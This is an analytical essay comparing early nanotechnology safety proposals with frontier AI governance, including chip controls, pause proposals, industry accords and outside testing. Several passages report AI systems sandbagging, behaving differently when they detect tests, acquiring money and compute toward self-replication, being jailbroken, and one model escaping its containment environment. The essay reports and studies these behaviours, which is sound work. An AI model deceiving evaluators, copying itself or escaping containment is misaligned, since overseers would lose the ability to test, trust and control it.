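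The AGI roadmap seems to have been the project behind the workshop that Goertzel and Pitt described, where experts failed to agree on tests of progress. They recommended judging systems by combining several evaluations. Agreed milestones would have helped regulators as well as researchers, since regulators need a way to tell which systems a law covers. But a roadmap mainly helps people build a technology, so the institute was applying to AI its method of promoting nanotechnology rather than its rules for controlling it.

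According to the Foresight Institute's history, the institute's 2010 conference was on the "synergy" between molecular manufacturing and AGI. The institute held a workshop on AI for scientific progress in 2016 and one on AI for atomic precision in 2017. These titles recall Drexler's original hope that automated engineering would help people design molecular machines. The history describes the institute's work on the nanotechnology guidelines from 2000 to 2006 but mentions no equivalent work for AI.

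### Drexler's AI services

Drexler returned to AI safety in public after a long gap. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) recalled discussing the subject in about 1990 with Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write up his ideas, which he did only after what he called "decades of procrastination". He remarked that people could once talk about advanced nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that now it was the other way round.

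He argued that people had imagined superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals because, before modern machine learning, the only intelligent systems they knew were people. By 2018 they could also look at real AI systems, which were products of research and development and mostly performed particular tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI could gradually automate it. AI would then improve faster and faster, but as a whole body of technology rather than as one machine rewriting itself.

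Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services would eventually do every kind of task at a superhuman level, including developing new services. His clearest example was a superb translation system, which would need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives. But it would still only translate text from one language to another, and Drexler did not consider such a system an agent.

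He separated learning from competence for the same reason. People call a child intelligent for being able to learn, and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems. In machine learning, learning a task and performing it can be separate stages, so a system can be very good at a task without learning anything more after training. He also thought developers could train a separate model to predict what people would think of a proposed action. A planning system could consult that model to avoid actions that many people would object to.

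Drexler argued that a collection of AI services could provide the benefits people expected from a general agent. He had done something similar with nanotechnology when he gave up free-moving assemblers for the nanofactory. In both cases he tried to show that the most frightening design was unnecessary. The comparison is an inference, since Drexler traced his ideas about AI to the conversations with Minsky.

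The two arguments also have a similar weakness, because people may still want to build a machine they don't need. Drexler accepted that many useful services, including self-driving cars, would be agents, and that no sharp definition separates agents from other systems. He also agreed that a system trained to maximise money and let loose on the internet without checks could lead to "nasty scenarios". He explains how developers could avoid such systems but gives them no new reason to, and a competitor might accept the risk.

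Drexler expected decision-makers to keep control at the highest level because they would not want to give up power. He tested this on a hard case, military planning. AI would handle tactics at machine speed, but strategy unfolds more slowly, so commanders would have time to choose among plans. They could ask to see different trade-offs among the effect on the enemy, the danger to civilians and the reaction of other countries.

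Sotala and Yampolskiy had already given reasons to doubt that people would keep this much control. Operators of some missile defences had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. In slower work, people might stop checking. Their example was APACHE, a program that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust it, following its advice may become routine and disagreeing with it difficult to justify. A commander given five excellent plans by a machine might also find it difficult to justify rejecting them all, especially if nobody on the staff could produce an alternative.

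A gradual process could also speed up suddenly. If people supply half the work of developing AI and machines do the rest in almost no time, development goes about twice as fast. If people supply only one percent, it can go a hundred times as fast. Sotala and Yampolskiy used a similar calculation to warn that the early stages of automation could give a false sense of security.

When someone asked whether Google and Facebook could be trusted to align their AI with human values, Drexler said he trusted Google more than Facebook. He added that he worried less about whether organisations could make aligned AI than about whether the organisations themselves were aligned with general goals. He had also worried more about the misuse of replicators than about accidents with them. He seems to have carried this judgement over to AI, where it is less secure because developers don't fully choose what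 a trained AI learns.

### Abundance and cooperation

Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann asked in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2018) how people could survive the dangers of both advanced nanotechnology and AI that exceeds human intelligence. In the subtitle they offered "decentralized approaches", whereas the Center had planned for one controller to authorise every product. The paper also covers computer security, which the Foresight Institute had put on the agenda of a members' meeting in 1995, describing it as important for the safe development of nanotechnology.

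They expected extraordinary economic growth, in which people would have little advantage over machines as workers. Returns to capital would also be extraordinary, so people who owned some could live well. They suggested that the least disruptive solution might be to distribute tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space.

A small share could become valuable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone receives rights worth $1,000 and the rights double in value every year. After ten years they would be worth about $1 million, even if the owner had earned no wages. Because nobody would have to give up existing property to fund this, it might cause less conflict than a large tax on the owners of AI companies.

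Rothblatt had also wanted every country to own a share, but her shares were in a monopoly that controlled self-replicating technology. Rights to space resources would give their owners wealth but no say over how others used AI, so on their own these rights would do nothing to prevent an attack or an accident.

The rights would also have value only while AIs or their owners respected them. Sotala and Yampolskiy raised this problem in discussing earlier proposals to protect people through property law. They noted that the number of working horses in Britain fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924, because engines had made many of them not worth feeding. Unlike horses, people can own property, but much more intelligent machines might persuade them to sell it in a series of bad but legal trades. This is a particular danger if the rights are tradeable. A rule against selling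 them for some years would help, but would also prevent sales that the owners had good reason to make.

The hope that plenty will reduce conflict goes back to Drexler's sealed laboratories and Phoenix's plan to give nanofactories away. It is reasonable for disputes over goods, but it applies less well to a government that wants to dominate its rivals, because two rivals cannot both have military superiority, however rich they are.

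Gubrud's point about automation is a further difficulty. Countries that trade with one another have something to lose if they quarrel. A country whose automated factories produce everything it needs has less reason to fight over resources, but also less to lose by leaving a treaty. Unclaimed resources in space might be easier to share because no country would have to give up anything it owned. But the countries closest to reaching them would gain least from sharing, and an agreement would need their support.

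## Which parts of the nanotechnology proposals fit AI, and which do not?

The proposals to control equipment fit AI better than they fitted nanotechnology, because the most capable AI depends on chips that very few companies can make. The design rules for replicators fit AI badly. Engineers would have chosen every part of a replicator, but AI developers train their models, and nobody can read a model's goals from the numbers that training produces. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's idea of a machine that makes only approved products makes sense for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but not for one that anybody can download.

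The table compares the two technologies on five points. "Frontier AI" means the most capable models at a given time.

| | Molecular manufacturing, as its planners imagined it | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Few, since the main raw material is carbon | Advanced chips, the machines that make them, and a lot of electricity |
| A small evader | Might finish alone, and one success could be decisive | Can adapt existing models, but would need a huge number of chips to pass the frontier |
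| Checkable design rules | Many, because engineers choose every part | Hardly any for a model's goals, more for chips and test results |
| Copying | A replicator builds its own hardware | A model is easy to copy but needs somebody's computers to run on |
| Products and the means of making them | Separable, if nanofactories keep to their restrictions | Hard to separate, because a model can help to build the next one |

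### Carbon and chips

Jacobstein saw no bottleneck in molecular manufacturing comparable to fissile material, because carbon is so common. Open Philanthropy thought the technology would probably let people make large numbers of new weapons with an extremely small manufacturing base, so inspectors might have no large factory to look for.

Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group that proposed a global pause in October 2026 described how few firms supply the equipment for making advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and it gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to smuggle.

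The group estimated that training a model well beyond today's would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Each chip would draw roughly one to two kilowatts, including cooling, so 300,000 chips would draw 300 to 600 megawatts, about the output of a gas-fired power station. A building that uses that much power is difficult to hide.

But the shortage of chips protects only the most advanced models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These results cover only cyber tasks, and the gap may be longer in other areas.

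According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the cost of developing a system with a given level of ability has also historically fallen quickly, so ensuring that every system with a dangerous ability has safeguards becomes harder over time. The institute still sees value in protecting the leading systems, because this gives defenders an "adaptation buffer" before the ability becomes cheap and widespread. Drexler wanted the leading democracies to use a similar interval to build active shields. A few months is not long to prepare defences, since many organisations take longer than that to replace old software.

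### Could a small evader finish alone?

The Foresight group argued that a 99.99 percent effective ban would fail because the 0.01 percent who evaded it would finish the work. With AI, one can put rough numbers on this.

Suppose that a training run beyond the frontier needs 300,000 chips for six months, and that an evader has 0.01 percent of them, or 30. At today's efficiency the run would take 5,000 years. But if better methods double efficiency every year, and the evader can use each improvement immediately, the run takes about 12 years, or about eight if efficiency triples every year. These numbers are invented, and they ignore the evader's other problems, such as finding expert staff.

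So the Foresight argument is wrong about the first years of a ban on frontier training, but it becomes serious later if researchers keep publishing more efficient methods. The researchers who wrote in Mint thought that a pause could last for a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training efficiency improves. They accepted that someone who trained a small model on one computer might go undetected. A pause that restricted only chips would probably slow efficiency research too, because researchers would have less hardware for experiments, but it wouldn't stop that research.

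A government or a large company that already owns the chips is a more plausible evader. It would have to convince the rest of the world for a long time that it was using them for something else, such as inference (running models that are already trained). Peterson's point that a large project is easy to monitor applies well to frontier AI, though size only helps if other countries have the right to inspect it.

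### Rules that an inspector can check

In 2001, Yudkowsky objected that an inspector could check a blueprint's encryption but not an AI's goals. His objection still holds. Developers now have far more ways to examine a model than he had, but none would let an inspector certify its goals.

OpenAI has proposed a rule based on something easier to measure. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called on 30 November for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. For the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they could reliably monitor what their models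 were doing.

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they called it their closest approximation to a model's IQ. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean, a kind of average, of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would score lower.

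An inspector could calculate a model's perplexity on text that the developer had never seen. The result would depend on the choice of text, and companies that divide text into pieces differently would have to adjust their figures before comparing them. A developer can also train a model to carry out tasks better without making it better at predicting text, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests as well. The larger difficulty is that perplexity measures ability, so an inspector could use it to determine which threshold a company had reached, but not whether the company could monitor the model.

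An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Tests of a replicator would not have had this problem, because a blueprint decodes the same way whether or not an inspector is present. The AI Security Institute confirmed that models can deliberately underperform when told to, in ways that are hard to detect. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming when it had not been told to, though a few models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. This is mildly reassuring about the models that existed then, but the search would have missed a model that underperformed without writing down its reasons.

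### Copying outside the laboratory

The Foresight Guidelines' firmest rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. For AI, the nearest equivalent to that environment is the internet.

The AI Security Institute tests whether models have the skills they would need to copy themselves. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and remain there.

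The tests are simplified, and the institute thought the models would be unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every stage in turn without anyone noticing. A system with a 60 percent chance of success at each of four independent stages, for example, would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

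Two later assessments leave the question open. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of autonomous replication. One gives weak evidence that current models can do it, and the other gives weak evidence that they can't. Neither showed a model sustaining itself without human help against realistic obstacles. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) has a bolder title, but it covers only whether a system could copy itself if it tried, not whether it would try.

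The Foresight rule was about capability, so an AI able to copy itself would break it even if it never tried. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have a similar rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger safeguards to particular abilities. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, autonomous replication was originally one of the abilities that required a set of safeguards called ASL-3. In 2024 Anthropic made replication a "checkpoint" that didn't require those safeguards, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic may have decided that other abilities were better signs of danger, but it relaxed the rule while models were getting much better at the relevant tests.

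Copying would also work differently, because a copied model still needs chips that somebody else has made. If each copy needed eight chips and an AI had gained control of 1,000, it could run 125 copies. Starting from one copy and doubling each round, it would reach that limit in seven rounds, and would then have to break into more computers or pay for them. This limit gives people who run data centres a chance to notice the copying, but a hundred copies of a capable system could still do a lot of harm.

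The rules against evolution hardly matter for AI. Computers can already copy a file exactly and check the result, so a model will not drift through copying errors. Models change because people retrain them, and encryption can't prevent that if whoever is retraining the model has the key. Encryption is still useful for keeping thieves from getting the weights.

### Products and the means of making them

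The Foresight group wanted to share the products of molecular manufacturing but not the tools, and Phoenix and Treder designed their restricted nanofactory to keep the two apart. An AI model that runs on its developer's servers is fairly similar, because customers send requests and the company can refuse the dangerous ones and correct a fault for everyone at once. Phoenix and Treder hoped that their controls would be virtually unbreakable, and AI safeguards fall far short of that. The AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system it has tested. For biological misuse, its experts needed ten minutes to find one in one system and more than seven hours in another released six months later. That is good progress if the aim is to delay misuse, but it would not have been enough for Phoenix and Treder's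 plan, which a single successful break could have defeated.

Open-weight models are more like unrestricted nanofactories. Users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any additional monitoring, and the developer can't fix copies on other people's computers. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, thought governments would have trouble controlling these models. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), he compared model weights to encryption software, which the US government failed to keep from spreading. He warned against any policy that depends heavily on controlling weights or software, because governments have done much better at controlling physical objects.

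The pause proposal in Mint would build the restriction into hardware. Under this "hardwired pause", manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that are practical only for running approved models. Some of these chips would have a particular model's weights built into their circuits. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available. This is closer to the restricted nanofactory than any other current proposal, and it has an advantage over Phoenix and Treder's version because a user can't make such a chip general-purpose by breaking a code.

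However, a restricted chip would not fully separate products from tools. An approved model can write software and suggest experiments, and so help someone build its successor, whereas a car from a nanofactory can't design a better nanofactory. Products and tools would be easier to separate if the approved models were poor at AI research, but the models would then be less useful to programmers and scientists.

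### Voluntary rules and proposed laws

The AI industry now has something like the Foresight Guidelines. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In December the White House announced dates for some of these measures, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review whether it is complying.

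This is stronger than the Foresight scorecards, on which developers scored themselves. But the companies write the minimum standards, and an auditor who checks a company against its own weak standard may have nothing to report. The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a goal that is at least specific enough for an outsider to investigate.

Insurance might give companies another reason to be careful. Jacobstein compared the Foresight group's plan to car insurance, which drivers have to buy. Insurers had no molecular manufacturing accidents to base prices on, but they have a few AI cases to study. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* mentions one in which Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped the environment meant to contain it. A few such cases may help insurers price ordinary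 damage, but they are of little use for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and on 30 November he published an outline for legislation that would require other companies to do the same. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the main parts. Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. The evaluators would have "employee-like access", and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

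The waiting period addresses the difficulty of separating products from tools by treating a new model as a tool for making AI, even if the company plans to sell it as a product. But it would only delay the model's use in making AI, and 90 days may not be long enough to find a subtle fault.

Amodei still thinks that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. In *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Barrett (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry. The same day, Andrea Miotti also called for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), urging governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning.

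These bans are narrower than the relinquishment Joy proposed in 2000, because people could keep the AI they have. They are a kind of fine-grained relinquishment, and they share the problem Sotala and Yampolskiy identified with it, that nobody knows exactly where the line between dangerous and harmless systems is. A legislator could use a measurable stand-in, such as the number of chips in a training run or OpenAI's perplexity, but either would sometimes permit a dangerous system or forbid a harmless one.

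An international agreement would raise the question of what to do about a government that refuses to take part, which the Center never answered. The hardwired pause offers a partial answer, because a country can't train frontier models without chips, and the countries that control the supply could refuse to sell them. They would have less influence over a country that already had a large stock or could make its own. The researchers also suggested internationally governed "scientific preserves" for training-capable chips, which resemble the single international programme Treder wanted for molecular manufacturing.

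Several of these measures resemble proposals for nanotechnology or early AI. Hibbard suggested both embedded inspectors and controls on chips in 2003. But resemblance doesn't show that anyone borrowed the idea, and nothing seems to connect the accord, Amodei's outline or the hardwired pause to the Foresight Institute, the Center or Hibbard. Inspectors and supply controls are obvious enough for people to think of independently, and nuclear policy is a better-known source for both. The documented links are the older ones, namely Yudkowsky's discussion of a Foresight rule and Bostrom's principle about the order of technologies.

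### What others have learned from nanotechnology

Andrew Maynard, who helped lead the US government's work on nanotechnology's health and environmental risks, thinks nanotechnology is a success story. He and Sean Dudley argued in a 2023 article for The Conversation that the field did well because it consulted toxicologists, campaigners, teachers and many others, including people who knew little about the science. They thought such people could often understand what a technology would mean for them without understanding how it worked. Maynard and Dudley complained that the White House was mainly consulting the heads of AI companies, and that Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

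Their complaint also applies to the accord of 2026, which the administration made with six companies. But it is hard to tell how much the consultation contributed to nanotechnology's success. Most of the products were new materials, which might have caused little trouble without it. Maynard and Dudley were also writing about how to govern particles, and they mentioned self-replicating machines only as one of the early fears. The experience supports consulting the public about AI that people already use, but it is weaker evidence about how to keep a government or company from building something catastrophic.

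In 2017, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* why molecular nanotechnology, the part of the field that failed, had grown so slowly. The simplest explanation was that its basic claims might be wrong. He also noticed that its supporters wrote for the public before doing much technical work, and dismissed the sciences closest to their own. Chemists resented the attention it received and worked to keep its supporters out. He found the same pattern in cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them.

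Muehlhauser stressed that he was very unsure whether any of this had made a difference. We can't tell from two fields with doubtful foundations what would have happened to a field with sound ones. If he was right, the advice is sensible for anyone starting a new area of safety research. It matters less to AI governance now, because the people calling for rules include the heads of the leading companies, and nobody can exclude them from the field.

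Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not with nanotechnology. He chose these examples mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or scientists had handled them, and also because they differed from one another. The omission of nanotechnology suggests that few influential people were citing it as a model by 2024.

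Vermeer concluded that the best way to govern AI depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, something like the nuclear system may suit it. If it is dangerous but widely accessible, the governance of genetic engineering may be a better guide. Frontier models fit the first description, and open-weight models come closer to the second as they improve. Molecular manufacturing might have become widely accessible much faster, because the first nanofactory would have been very hard to build but each one could then have made the next.

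He was also doubtful about a moratorium on AI unless people first agreed on the risks. The biologists who paused their work before Asilomar belonged to a small field, worried about specific experiments, and wanted to avoid rules written by outsiders. AI companies also want to avoid such rules, but much more money is at stake, and a promise to pause by some companies may only help the others.

### The difference that arrival makes

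Arguably, all these comparisons are misleading because AI exists and molecular manufacturing does not. Unlike laboratories that adopted the Foresight Guidelines, AI companies have to give up something real for safety. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for safety work, and cited what it lost by doing so as a reason for common standards. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

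People who remember grey goo as a false alarm would be mistaken to expect the same of warnings about AI, because no further breakthrough is needed to show that capable AI is possible.

This is a good reason not to use nanotechnology's history to predict what will happen with AI. It is a weaker reason to ignore the old proposals, because the most ambitious current ones also concern a machine that nobody has built. The Sanders bill and OpenAI's limits are both about superintelligence, and its design might differ from what the people writing the rules expect, much as the nanofactory made the Foresight group's rules for replicators outdated.

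Rules about chips could become outdated in a similar way if someone finds a training method that needs far fewer of them. Rules about outside testing would be less affected, because outside evaluators with access to a company could examine a new kind of system just as well as an old one. But they could not examine a system built in secret by a company or government that had never let them in.
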